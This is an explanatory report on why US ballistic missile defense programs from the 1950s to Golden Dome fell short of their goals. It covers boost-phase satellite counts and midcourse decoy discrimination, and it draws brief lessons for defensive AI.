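# Why ballistic missile defense kept underdelivering and what it implies for defensive AI

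## How missile defense works and what its programs delivered

Ballistic missile defense is the effort to destroy an attacking missile or its warhead before it reaches its target. A ballistic missile burns its engines only at the start of its flight and then coasts like a thrown stone. One with a range above 5,500 km is an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM. The United States has been trying to develop defenses against ICBMs since the late 1950s. It has built, redesigned and abandoned several systems, and each delivered less than its sponsors promised.

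People now have similar hopes for artificial intelligence. Defensive AI is AI used to prevent, detect or limit harm from cyber, biological or information attacks. Examples include a program that finds a flaw in a bank's software before a thief does and a system that spots an unusual outbreak in hospital records. Missile defense is an expensive and well-documented case of promised protection that fell short. This report examines which causes of that shortfall are specific to missiles and which are likely to recur with AI.

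### One missile's flight

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines what it would take to stop a single North Korean ICBM, or ten fired in quick succession. A missile aimed at Boston would travel about 11,000 km in roughly 40 minutes, and one aimed at Los Angeles would have less distance to cover.

The boost phase, while the engines burn, lasts three to five minutes for most current ICBMs, though North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 seems to burn for only about 170 seconds. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the bright exhaust within a minute. Radars near the launch also detect the missile within that time, including two in Japan and those on any American Aegis warships in the area. A hit during this phase would be very valuable because it would destroy the warhead and everything else on board before any of it separates. The United States has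 nothing in service that could do this, but designers have proposed interceptors (the missiles or satellites that a defender fires at an attacking missile) on drones, on aircraft and in orbit.

The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops, and it lasts some 20 to 30 minutes. The warhead, about a meter long, coasts through space alongside the spent rocket stage, scraps of insulation and any decoys the attacker has packed. They all follow the same path because there is no air to slow the lighter objects. Large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track the group. Two more radars, one on a floating platform and one at Clear, Alaska, attempt discrimination, which means telling the warhead apart from the debris and decoys.

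Fire-control centers then launch interceptors from silos in Alaska and California. Each booster accelerates a kill vehicle to about 7.2 km per second. This vehicle is 1.4 meters long and destroys its target by collision alone. Engineers load its computer in advance with data on what the warhead should look like. About a minute before impact, its infrared sensor detects the candidate objects as points of light, and their shapes become visible only in the last few seconds. The computer selects one object, and small thrusters steer the vehicle into its path. A radar and a set of satellite sensors then provide data for assessing what the collision destroyed.

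The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km, and it lasts less than a minute. Air drag strips away light decoys, but this helps the defender only in the final ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. An interceptor has to be based very near the target to arrive in time, so a terminal defense can cover little more than a metropolitan area or a military base. The United States has good terminal systems against shorter-range missiles. It has proposed adapting one of them to intercept ICBMs but has not deployed it for that purpose.

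In a missile flight of half an hour or more, the defender can currently strike only during the long middle stretch, when decoys work best. A command system has to connect the sensors and weapons within that time. Senior officers see a key role for AI in the newest version of this system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

### What each program set out to do

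The Army began Nike Zeus in the late 1950s to defend the United States against Soviet ICBMs with nuclear-tipped interceptors. In a 1962 test over the Pacific, a Zeus passed close enough to a target warhead to have destroyed it in a real attack. The Kennedy administration still declined to deploy the system, because its radars could handle only a few objects at once and a Soviet attack would include many, including decoys.

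Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a successor, Sentinel, in September 1967, with the smaller goal of protecting cities from a light Chinese attack. *A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989) quotes his admission that no system then in prospect would provide "an impenetrable shield" over the country. People living near the planned interceptor sites protested, and in 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, whose main purpose was to protect American missile silos. In a decade the goal had changed from defending the population against the Soviet Union to defending some of the weapons needed for retaliation.

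In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, partly to remove a reason for building more offensive missiles. A 1974 amendment limited each country to one site with at most 100 launchers. Safeguard's single site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on October 1, 1975. The House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, and the Army took its interceptors out of service early in 1976.

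President Ronald Reagan revived the larger ambition on March 23, 1983, with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He wanted to protect people as well as silos, and to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." Researchers worked on chemical lasers, particle beams, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and Brilliant Pebbles, a planned large network of small interceptor satellites. Research on Brilliant Pebbles and the beam weapons did not yield technology mature enough to deploy, according to Brookings's *The Limits of U.S. Missile Defense* (2015). President George H. W. Bush narrowed the program to defense against limited strikes, and in 1993 the Clinton administration cancelled Brilliant Pebbles and moved the money toward regional defenses.

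Scholars still disagree somewhat about why SDI ended. Lakoff and York, writing before it was over, blamed its origins, arguing that a president with no technical training had launched it on political judgment, without the usual expert review, to pursue something engineers could not yet build. York's view carries some weight because he had been the Pentagon's first director of defense research and engineering. The historian Aaron Bateman, who has since worked from declassified archives, agrees in *The "Golden Dome"* (2026) that there were many technical problems but finds that the turn toward ground-based midcourse defense came mainly from politics at the end of the Cold War. The two accounts are compatible. The technology was not ready, and there was much less reason to keep paying for it once the Soviet threat receded.

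The next homeland program had a more modest goal. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 called for a defense against a "limited" attack, which people understood to mean a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, or an accidental launch by Russia or China. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and ordered a working system by 2004. The result was the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the system of silos in Alaska and California. To meet the deadline, the administration exempted GMD from the Pentagon's "fly before you buy" rule. According to the American Physical Society group, the military installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed any intercept test. GMD now has 44 interceptors and has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, all of them scripted. The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon office that runs GMD, tried to replace the kill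 vehicle but gave up in 2019, after the cost tripled.

Regional defenses did better. The Army developed Patriot against aircraft and later adapted it to short-range missiles. The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) works at greater heights and longer ranges. Both are meant to protect troops, bases and allied cities from missiles that fly hundreds of kilometers or a few thousand, usually with conventional warheads. By 2015 THAAD had hit eleven targets out of eleven since its redesign in 2006, according to Brookings. Tests are easier than combat, but that was also true for GMD, which had passed only nine of seventeen tests by then.

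Brookings also reports that the goals of homeland defense shrank. SDI's planners prepared for thousands of incoming warheads, the first Bush administration for 200 or fewer, and the planners of the 1999 system for a couple of dozen at most. The Biden administration's 2022 policy review lowered the goals further. It still justified GMD by the North Korean threat, but its aims included reassuring allies and "injecting doubt" into an adversary's calculations. Congress had broadened the goal in 2016 by removing the word "limited" from the law, but in 2019 it made nuclear deterrence the official answer to Russian and Chinese ICBMs.

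### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump widened the goal again on January 27, 2025. His executive order, *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025), made it policy to defend the country against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland." It called for plans to stop missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries," which include Russia and China, and for large numbers of interceptors in orbit. The program soon became known as Golden Dome. That May, in *Remarks on United States Missile Defense and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) spoke of "forever ending the missile threat to the American homeland," with a success rate very close to 100 percent. He said the system would cost about $175 billion and take about three years.

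Some officials have since gradually narrowed their descriptions of Golden Dome. At a House hearing on April 15, 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who leads the program, said the Pentagon would not produce space-based interceptors unless they proved affordable and scalable, according to Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome czar signals space-based interceptors not guaranteed, as DoD weighs cost* (2026). Another Pentagon official at the hearing still called Golden Dome a comprehensive defense, according to Vergun's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* (2026).

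Guetlein stated the program's priorities most clearly on September 17, 2026, when he said that defense against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack" came first. Decapitation here means a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes two stages. The first, due in 2028, mostly connects existing equipment to meet those two threats. The second, due in 2035, would add directed-energy weapons such as lasers, along with new sensors and communications.

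The 2025 order still stands, and in August 2026 twelve contractors passed a first round of ground tests for space-based interceptors. But the Pentagon has scheduled a defense against small attacks for 2028, which is close to what Congress asked for in 1999. In May 2025 the finished system was due in three years. By November 2026 the Pentagon was aiming for an initial capability by the summer of 2028 and completion in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The program office now puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office has estimated $1.2 trillion for a system that would carry out the whole order.

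### Falling short of what

Underdelivering here means falling short of the goal a program's own sponsors set. A system that stops five missiles has underdelivered only if its sponsors promised more. By this measure, THAAD has done well in tests and SDI did badly. GMD is the most informative case because its goal was modest.

The American Physical Society group estimates that the United States has spent about $400 billion in 2020 dollars on ballistic missile defense since 1957, mostly on stopping ICBMs. The group concludes that no system so far has been shown to be effective against realistic ICBM threats. It rates current capabilities against North Korea as low and expects them to stay low for the next 15 years. This doesn't prove that the systems would fail, since nobody has ever fired an ICBM at the United States and the tests have been easier than an attack would be. Still, the group considered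 only the easier part of the problem, leaving out Russia and China as well as multiple and maneuvering warheads. Its members came from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories as well as from arms-control organizations. A 2012 National Academies study reached a similar verdict on GMD.

Advocates of missile defense reply that a limited defense is worth having. Peters, in *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, a chapter in the Heritage Foundation's 2026 survey of American military strength, argues that an enemy might fire a dozen missiles at the United States to frighten it into a settlement. A defense able to destroy a hundred missiles would remove that option, because any attack large enough to get through would also bring massive retaliation. The physicists' group argues that because one warhead on a city could kill a million people, a defense gives decisive protection only when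 it is nearly perfect. The group grants that limited defenses may be seen as useful for deterrence or bargaining but leaves that question aside. The two sides disagree mostly about what a defense is for. A modest failure rate is disastrous if the aim is to save a city, but doubt alone may deter an enemy planning a small coercive strike. Peters writes that the system must defeat repeated attacks "or seem to be able to," and flight tests cannot measure how it seems to an adversary. Peters is closer to the physicists on current US defenses, and allows that the GMD interceptors may no longer be enough even against a rogue state.

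Advocates also argue that politics stopped the programs before engineers could finish. The 2025 executive order says that Reagan's program "was canceled before its goal could be realized," and Peters blames administrations and Congresses of both parties for unsteady priorities and funding. This is partly right. Safeguard's site closed within months of opening, and Golden Dome already depends on one-off budget bills that Senate appropriators say put it at risk. But a program's cancellation is not evidence that it would have worked if finished, and GMD does not fit the argument very well, since it has been in the field since 2004 and presidents of both parties have kept funding it. The argument is strongest for Brilliant Pebbles, which was never deployed, though even there it is possible to calculate how many satellites such a system would need without launching one.

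## Why hitting missiles during launch takes thousands of satellites

Brilliant Pebbles was one of several plans to destroy missiles during the boost phase. Even critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative saw the appeal. In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) pointed out that a booster is larger and more fragile than a warhead. Its exhaust is also visible from very far away, and it is a single target until its engines stop. After that, a heavy Soviet missile like the SS-18 could release ten warheads and dozens of decoys, and a full Soviet attack would become hundreds of thousands of objects in space. Bethe and colleagues thought that defending the whole country would be hopeless unless the defense destroyed most of the missiles before that happened.

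Interceptors have little time to reach a missile while its booster is burning. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) calculates how much for a solid-fuel ICBM that burns for three minutes. Early-warning satellites can't reliably detect the missile for the first 30 seconds, and the defense then needs about 15 seconds of tracking to estimate where an interceptor could meet it. A hit in the last five seconds comes too late, because the booster has already given the warhead nearly all the speed it needs. That leaves the interceptor 130 seconds to reach the missile if the defense fires at the first opportunity, or 100 if someone takes 30 seconds to decide whether to fire.

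Interceptors on ships or drones usually can't cover the distance in that time. The American Physical Society group modeled a fast, 5 km-per-second interceptor stationed off the North Korean coast. The group found no safe position from which it could stop a Hwasong-18 fired at Boston from northern or northwestern North Korea, even if the decision to fire the interceptor took no time. The missile flies inland over China, so the interceptor has to chase it from behind.

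Putting the interceptors in orbit solves the geographic problem, since satellites can pass directly over North Korea, China or Russia. But a satellite 300 km up circles the Earth about every hour and a half while the Earth turns underneath it, so it spends only a few minutes near any particular launch site before moving on. A satellite that stays above one spot has to orbit at about 36,000 km, much too far away to reach a missile in two minutes. The defender therefore needs enough low satellites that another one arrives as each one leaves.

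### Counting the satellites

The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors that must be in orbit for one to be within reach of a given launch. In 1990 Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, two weapons physicists who favored Brilliant Pebbles, published a simple way to estimate it. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, by Stein, Lewis and Lair, applies this method to today's missiles.

An interceptor with speed v can travel v × (burn time − release time) before the missile's engines stop. The burn time is how long the engines run, and the release time is the delay between the missile's launch and the firing of the interceptor. If the missiles are spread over an area of radius r, the interceptor's effective reach is this distance plus r. Each interceptor covers a circle of area π × reach².

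The satellites have to be spread over a much larger area. The Earth's surface is 4πR², where R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km. Orbits can be tilted so that the satellites never go further north or south than they need to, and z is the share of the surface that they do pass over. For a northern limit of latitude L, z equals the sine of L. Dividing the large area by the small one gives the absentee ratio:

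absentee ratio = 4 × z × R² ÷ (r + v × (burn time − release time))²

If an enemy launches m missiles together, the defender needs m interceptors within reach at once, so the constellation must contain N = m × the absentee ratio interceptors.

Stein and colleagues' North Korean example uses a missile base, disguised as a golf course, that seems to have room for four mobile launchers. The launch pads are so close together that r is 0.15 km. The northern limit is the top of North Korea, at 42.9°, which makes z about 0.68. If the interceptors fly at 4 km per second and the defense releases them 30 seconds after launch, each has 160 seconds to reach a missile that burns for 190 seconds, and can travel about 640 km in that time. The absentee ratio is about 270, so four missiles require about 1,080 interceptors. If the missile burns for only 100 seconds, the reach falls to 280 km and the defense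 needs about 5,630 interceptors. Stein and colleagues also report more than 5,000 for this case.

The table gives the result for other burn times, with everything else unchanged.

| Missile | Burn time (seconds) | Interceptor's reach (km) | Interceptors needed for four missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15, liquid fuel | 289 | 1,036 | 410 |
| Typical solid-fuel ICBM | 190 | 640 | 1,080 |
| Hwasong-18, solid fuel | 170 | 560 | 1,410 |
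| Fast-burning design | 100 | 280 | 5,630 |
| Very fast-burning design | 60 | 120 | 30,600 |

The number of satellites needed rises steeply because the area each interceptor can cover is proportional to the square of its reach. Going from 190 to 100 seconds cuts the interceptor's flying time by a little more than half, so the defender needs five times as many satellites.

These estimates are low because the model assumes that every interceptor hits and reaches full speed instantly. A defender who wants two shots at each missile has to double the constellation. The American Physical Society group used a more detailed method that allowed for acceleration. It calculated that stopping one Hwasong-18 would take at least 1,600 interceptors if the defender fired without taking time to decide, compared with about 500 under the simple formula. Stopping ten launched together would take 16,000, or 36,000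 if the defender took 30 seconds to decide.

Other published totals differ because they assume different threats and reaction times. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) cites an estimate by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute that 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth, which would cover a single missile. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that about 7,800 satellites would be needed for ten missiles, apparently assuming a release time of around 15 seconds.

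The number of satellites needed depends on how many missiles the enemy launches at once, not on how many it owns. According to the physicists' group, new satellites move into place about every 200 seconds, so a defense that can stop one missile can also stop ten if the enemy spaces out the launches, though an enemy has no reason to do so.

### The attacker's cheaper move

The defender can choose the interceptor's speed and try to shorten the release time, but the attacker chooses the burn time. North Korea has already shortened the burn time of some of its missiles by adding the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 to the older Hwasong-15, which more than tripled the number of interceptors needed to stop four missiles. It had other reasons to want solid fuel, such as being able to launch missiles more quickly.

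The 100-second missile in the North Korean example is hypothetical, and Stein and colleagues don't claim that the country could build one now. But engineers have studied such missiles for decades. Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the hydrogen bomb, estimated in 1990 that a 100-second solid-fuel ICBM would weigh only about 5 percent more than an ordinary one. An earlier study for the panel that advised on SDI reportedly found that designers could cut the burn time to 60 seconds and lose less than 20 percent of the payload. Bethe and colleagues listed a fast-burning version of the American MX missile that stops burning after 50 seconds, at an altitude of only 90 km.

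An attacker who is replacing old missiles anyway would pay little extra for this. The defender would have to buy several times as many satellites before the new missiles entered service.

The number of satellites needed also rises with the number of missiles. The Hami field in western China has 110 silos within a radius of about 25 km. Stein and colleagues assume its missiles burn for about 190 seconds. With 4 km per second interceptors and a 30-second release time, the formula gives about 27,300 satellites. SpaceX's Starlink, which only relays internet traffic, is the largest constellation ever built and has about 10,500.

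The defender would also have to keep replacing the satellites, because there is still enough air at these heights to drag them down. Starlink's last about five years, so Stein and colleagues assume that a fifth of any constellation needs replacing each year. For Hami, that would mean launching about 5,500 interceptors a year to keep the constellation at full size.

Russia's Sarmat, the liquid-fuel successor to the SS-18, looks much easier to defend against. The larger of the two fields due to receive it has 34 silos spread over a radius of about 52 km, and the formula gives only about 2,640 interceptors. Stein and colleagues estimate that a constellation twice that size, with two interceptors for each missile, would cost about $4 billion plus $115 million a year, but their own assumptions suggest both figures are too low. They put each interceptor at $1.3 million, which they call the extreme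 low end, so 5,300 of them would cost almost $7 billion before launch costs. Replacing a fifth of them each year would cost more than $1 billion.

The bigger problem with the Sarmat result is that it counts an intercept as successful even if most of the warheads have already been released. The missile probably burns for about 245 seconds, but the calculation gives the interceptor another 100. During that time the missile's "bus," a small final stage, releases the warheads one after another, so an interceptor that arrives near the end destroys an almost empty bus. Stein and colleagues call this the leakage problem, and they accept that most of Sarmat's warheads would get through. Requiring a hit before the engines stop roughly doubles the constellation, to about 5,500. Even a much earlier hit on the bus may come too late. A Defense Science Board review of a dozen missiles, cited by Wright,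 found that they could release objects within 10 to 20 seconds after the engines stop.

An interceptor that hits the booster in time stops the engine but may leave the warhead intact, and the warhead then comes down short of its target. Specialists call this the shortfall problem. A warhead from a North Korean missile could land in Russia, China, Canada or another part of the United States, though the American Physical Society group notes that it would probably come down on thinly populated land. Protecting Alaska as well as the cities further south requires hitting a Hwasong-18 about 20 seconds earlier, which takes even more satellites.

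### Beams, pebbles and 600 seconds

SDI's researchers first hoped to reduce the number of satellites by using beam weapons. Laser light travels at 300,000 km per second, so it would reach a missile almost instantly, and a laser's coverage would depend only on its range. Bethe and colleagues mapped the coverage of an orbiting laser with a range of 3,000 km. The formula gives an absentee ratio of about 18 for that range, compared with hundreds or thousands for interceptors. Each laser would still have to keep its beam on one missile long enough to damage it before turning to the next.

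Another proposal, the X-ray laser, did not need permanent satellites. It was a nuclear explosive surrounded by thin metal fibers, which would turn some of the explosion's energy into narrow beams in the microsecond before the device destroyed itself. Submarines in the northern Indian Ocean would launch it when an attack began. But like an interceptor, it would have to get into position and fire while the missiles' engines were still burning, and even for missiles from the nearest Soviet silos, that meant traveling at least 940 km first.

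Physicists disagreed so strongly about using lasers and particle beams against ballistic missiles that the American Physical Society commissioned a review. *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, released in April 1987, concluded that the technology had to improve by factors of 100 to 1 million or more before it would perform acceptably, according to The Scientist's *APS*, which printed extracts. The journalist Peter Gwynne reported that SDI's supporters questioned whether the panel should have interpreted its subject so broadly, but their complaint was about the panel's wider comments on SDI policy and did not change the technical gap.

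Beam weapons have improved since then, but not nearly enough. The society's 2025 group cites an estimate that a well-focused 3-megawatt laser could disable a solid-fuel ICBM from up to 300 km away. The lasers now on some American destroyers produce 60 kilowatts, a fiftieth of that power, and can destroy only soft targets at short range. The group reports widespread agreement that lasers able to stop ICBMs in the boost phase won't be feasible within 15 years, yet Golden Dome's date for directed-energy weapons is 2035.

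By 1987 the SDI office was emphasizing weapons that destroy a missile by colliding with it, and Brilliant Pebbles came out of this work. Each "pebble" had its own sensors, so it wouldn't depend on a separate network of satellites to find its target. It sat in a "life jacket" that supplied power and protection until it fired. Designers expected each interceptor to weigh about 45 kg, and the first phase of the plan called for 4,600.

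Canavan and Teller argued in 1990 that this system would cost less than the missiles it defeated, and they proposed a trial constellation of 100 for $1 billion. Their case depended heavily on having 600 seconds between the launch of an SS-18 and the release of its last warhead. Stein and colleagues checked this against the Dnepr, a Russian space rocket that uses the SS-18's first two stages, and calculated that the engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. For most of the 600 seconds, the bus was releasing warheads. With a 30-second delay before interceptors are released, using 250 seconds in the formula instead of 600 makes the constellation almost seven times as large.

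The assumed speed was optimistic too. Canavan and Teller assumed interceptors that could fly at 6 km per second, as did most studies of Brilliant Pebbles. When Boeing started on the problem in 1987, existing technology could have reached about 1 km per second. A prototype intended for a failed 1992 test would have reached 2 km per second, a third of the assumed speed. Interceptors that slow need about nine times as many satellites.

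Garwin's reply that year, "Brilliant Pebbles Won't Do," focused on the attacker's choices. The Soviet Union already had the mobile SS-25, which he estimated burned for 180 seconds. Russian data later gave 186 seconds for a space rocket based on it. He argued that the Soviets could go on to build single-warhead missiles that burned for 100 seconds and had almost nothing to release afterward. Cutting the burn time from 600 seconds to 100 multiplies the number of satellites needed by more than 60.

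Canavan and Teller had some reason to concentrate on the SS-18. It was the most threatening missile in the Soviet force, it sat in silos at known locations, and Moscow could not have replaced it quickly. But a defense against the SS-18 alone would have been useful only while Moscow relied on that missile, and the SS-25 was already in service.

The program ended mainly for political reasons, and Donald Baucom, a historian at the Missile Defense Agency, reached the same conclusion. In 1994 the Clementine probe carried sensors developed for Brilliant Pebbles to the Moon. Wright uses a scaled-up version of one of these sensors to estimate what an interceptor would weigh today.

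### Cheap launch and faster software

Supporters of Golden Dome say that conditions have changed since 1990, and in some ways they have. Commercial companies have cut the cost of reaching low orbit by a factor of about 20, according to the American Physical Society group, and Starlink has shown that a company can mass-produce thousands of satellites. A constellation that would have been unrealistic under the first Bush administration is now at least possible to launch.

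The price of a launch affects the cost of each satellite but not the number needed. An attacker can also cancel the saving from cheaper launches by building missiles that burn out sooner, which leaves interceptors less time to reach them. If the whole cost of an interceptor in orbit fell by a factor of 20, cutting the interceptor's available flying time by a factor of about 4.5 would restore the original bill. For an attacker starting from the Hwasong-15, that means a missile with a burn time of 88 seconds. The Hwasong-18 already offsets a good part of such a saving.

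Launching satellites this heavy is still expensive. At SpaceX's current commercial price of about $4,200 per kilogram, launching a 700 kg interceptor satellite would cost about $3 million, more than twice the construction cost that Stein and colleagues assume.

Some companies hope to make the satellites much lighter. In 2025 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed Brilliant Swarms, a network of up to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kg each, for $25 billion. Wright calculated that the kill vehicle alone, with the fuel it needs to steer into an accelerating missile, would weigh about 95 kg, and it would also need a rocket to push it out of orbit toward the target. The company planned to group the satellites in fives, which would leave gaps so wide that some interceptors would have to travel about 950 km. With 30 seconds allowed for a decision, they couldn't get there in time. Spacing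 the satellites evenly would reduce the distance to about 500 km, but each would still have to weigh around 2,500 kg, and some places would have only one interceptor within reach.

Doubling the interceptors' speed cuts the number of satellites needed to about a quarter, but it makes each satellite much heavier. A rocket has to carry the fuel that accelerates the rest of its fuel, so its mass grows much faster than its speed. Wright calculated that a satellite weighs about 745 kg if its interceptor gains 4.1 km per second, and 10,900 kg if it gains 9.1 km per second. Stein and colleagues compared interceptor speeds of 4, 6 and 8 km per second and found that the constellation with the fastest interceptors was the smallest but also the most expensive.

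The remaining hope is to fire interceptors sooner. Golden Dome's director, General Guetlein, has called command and control the program's "secret sauce," and the program's first large tests were meant to check software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In November 2026 the deputy director said the command system had passed its tests "with flying colors," though DefenseScoop had difficulty getting details.

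If faster command cuts the release time from 30 seconds to 15, the constellation needed for four missiles that burn for 100 seconds shrinks from about 5,630 satellites to 3,820. For missiles that burn for 190 seconds, the reduction is smaller, from 1,080 to 900. But the formula uses only the difference between burn time and release time, so an attacker who shortens the burn by 15 seconds exactly cancels the improvement.

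Interceptors can also be fired too early. Booz Allen's presenters suggested that AI tracking would allow interceptors to be fired very soon after a launch. Wright replies that the missile moves less than 10 km between 30 and 45 seconds, so even a very good computer could learn little about where it is going. An interceptor fired on so little information needs extra fuel to correct its course, which makes the satellite heavier. A release time of 15 seconds leaves no time for human judgment, and Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch. An enemy could also use cheap unarmed rockets to draw interceptors out of orbit.

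The strongest case for these weapons is against a missile like Sarmat, which burns slowly and sits in a known silo. President Vladimir Putin has suggested that it could approach the United States over the South Pole, where American radars are sparse. An interceptor above the silo would have a chance of hitting it whichever way it flew. But the Arms Control Association reports that flight tests of the new interceptors won't begin until 2027, and the physicists' group expects a full constellation to take a decade or more to design and build. It would have to be large enough to counter the missiles Russia has by then. Russia's new Yars-M reportedly gives each warhead its own small propulsion unit, so it doesn't need a bus that spends minutes releasing them one by one.

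## Why warheads are hard to tell from decoys

The midcourse phase gives the defense much more time than the boost phase does, and it lets interceptors at two sites try to protect a whole country. But by then the missile has released everything it was carrying, and the defense has to work out which object is the warhead.

Tracking the objects doesn't show which ones are warheads. Gravity pulls on an object with a force proportional to its mass, and the object's acceleration is that force divided by its mass, so the mass cancels out. A one-kilogram balloon and a warhead weighing several hundred kilograms will follow the same path if they start from the same place at the same velocity.

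In the atmosphere, drag slows light decoys more than warheads because the decoys have more frontal area relative to their mass. *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (National Academies, 2012) estimates that the decoys begin to lag noticeably at altitudes between 70 and 100 km. That is too late for the US Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system, because its kill vehicles work only in space and the defender has to launch them long before the decoys start to fall behind.

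Until then, the defense has to judge objects by how they appear to radar and infrared sensors. A radar measures an object's distance, its speed toward or away from the radar, and how strongly it reflects the signal. Shorter wavelengths give more detail, so an X-band radar, with waves about 3 cm long, can also pick up an object's shape and how it spins or wobbles. Early-warning radars use waves of about 70 cm and are better suited to tracking. Infrared sensors measure the heat an object gives off, which depends on its temperature, size and surface.

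None of these measurements directly reveals an object's weight or contents. In 1989 the Army Science Board, a panel of technical advisers, reviewed the first phase planned under the Strategic Defense Initiative. It found that the design relied on "hoped-for detectable differences" in the objects' emissions, shapes and motions.

### Decoys and disguises

*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) examined how an attacker could remove or hide the differences between warheads and decoys. Eleven physicists and engineers wrote it from public information, in a study organized by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

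The obvious way to hide a warhead is to release light copies of it. Each copy has to match the warhead's shape, radar reflection, temperature and wobble, and may need a small heater to keep it at the right temperature. A 1987 estimate suggested that such decoys could weigh as little as a few kilograms. But one consistent difference between the copies and the warhead is enough to let the defense identify all the copies. An attacker can reduce this risk by making the decoys differ slightly from each other, so that the warhead doesn't stand out.

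An attacker can also make the warhead look like a decoy, which is called antisimulation. The attacker might put the warhead inside a balloon of metal-coated plastic and release it with many empty ones. Radar waves can't pass through the metal. The warhead may warm its balloon, but heaters or surface coatings can give the empty balloons similar temperatures. *Defending the United States* (Sankaran and Fetter, 2022) quotes Richard Garwin's argument that a decoy matching a real warhead in every observable way may be costly and difficult to build, but that it is much easier to make the warhead look like a cheap decoy.

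A defense that tries to save time by discarding objects that look nothing like a warhead may discard a disguised warhead, particularly if the attacker has also included a decoy that looks like a bare warhead.

Chaff is a cloud of thin wires that reflect radar strongly because each is half the radar's wavelength long. An attacker can hide the warhead in one cloud and release several empty ones. A pound of chaff may contain millions of wires, but they drift apart, so each dispenser has to keep releasing them throughout the flight. Chaff also does little to hide the warhead from infrared sensors.

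Even without any of these devices, the defense has to distinguish the warhead from the spent rocket stage and other debris. The attacker can add fragments by deliberately breaking up the last stage, and some of them may reflect radar about as strongly as the warhead. According to the American Physical Society group, North Korea has shown that it can break up a rocket stage.

A nuclear explosion in space can disrupt the sensors. The group describes a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km, which would create a region of electrically charged gas more than 400 km across. Within 15 minutes, the region would extend from an altitude below 300 km to one of nearly 1,000 km. Pentagon research in 1963 found that even much smaller and thinner regions caused average errors of 4 km in ultra-high-frequency radar tracking and made an object's apparent radar reflection vary by a factor of 10,000.

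Higher-frequency signals get through better because the loss falls with the square of the frequency, so a radar working at ten times the frequency has a hundredth of the loss. X-band radars might therefore keep tracking for part of the flight, though they would be less able to tell objects apart. The attacker would usually have to use up a warhead to create this blackout. North Korea may also be unable to produce a one-megaton explosion, since Sankaran and Fetter estimate its largest test, in 2017, at more than 100 kilotons.

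### How decoys use up interceptors

Suppose a missile releases one warhead in a balloon and 20 empty balloons, and the defense can't tell them apart. The American Physical Society group expects the defense to fire four or five interceptors at each unidentified object. At four each, the defense would need 84 interceptors for the 21 objects, but GMD has 44.

The defense fires several interceptors at each target because single interceptors are unreliable. GMD's test record suggests that each has about a 55 percent chance of hitting. If the defense fires four and their misses are independent, which is a generous assumption, the chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 percent. The defense could instead spread its 44 interceptors across all 21 objects, about two each, and have roughly an 80 percent chance of destroying the warhead, but that would leave nothing to fire at a second missile.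 Five such missiles arriving together would present 105 objects, and the chance of hitting any particular warhead would fall to about 23 percent.

Adding interceptors doesn't help much if decoys are cheap. The system planned in 2000 was to have up to 250 interceptors. Sessler and colleagues considered an attack by ten missiles carrying a total of two nuclear warheads and 500 decoys. Even if every interceptor hit the object it was aimed at, at least one warhead would get through about 75 percent of the time.

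The sensors don't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose the defense scores each object for how much it resembles a warhead and ignores everything below a cutoff. With four shots at each remaining object, it needs:

interceptors = 4 × (warheads kept + decoys kept)

In the example with 20 empty balloons, rejecting half of them cuts the requirement from 84 interceptors to 44, the number deployed. But raising the cutoff also makes the defense more likely to ignore the warhead. The table shows this for a hypothetical sensor whose scores for balloons and warheads each follow a bell curve. The average warhead scores two standard deviations higher than the average balloon.

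| Balloons rejected | Chance of ignoring the warhead | Interceptors needed if the warhead is kept | Chance of destroying the warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84 | 96% |
| 50% | 2% | 44 | 94% |
| 75% | 9% | 24 | 87% |
| 90% | 24% | 12 | 73% |

A missed warhead may destroy a city, while a wasted shot only uses up an interceptor. A defender facing one missile should therefore set a low cutoff and fire at almost anything plausible. A defender facing five missiles would run out of interceptors that way. At four shots per object, 44 interceptors cover 11 objects, so the defense has to reject 94 of the 100 balloons to have enough for all five warheads. With the same sensor, a cutoff that strict would also reject about a third of the warheads.

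The scores are useless if the balloon with the warhead is disguised so well that it scores no differently from the empty ones. A defense that then rejects half the objects will reject the warhead half the time.

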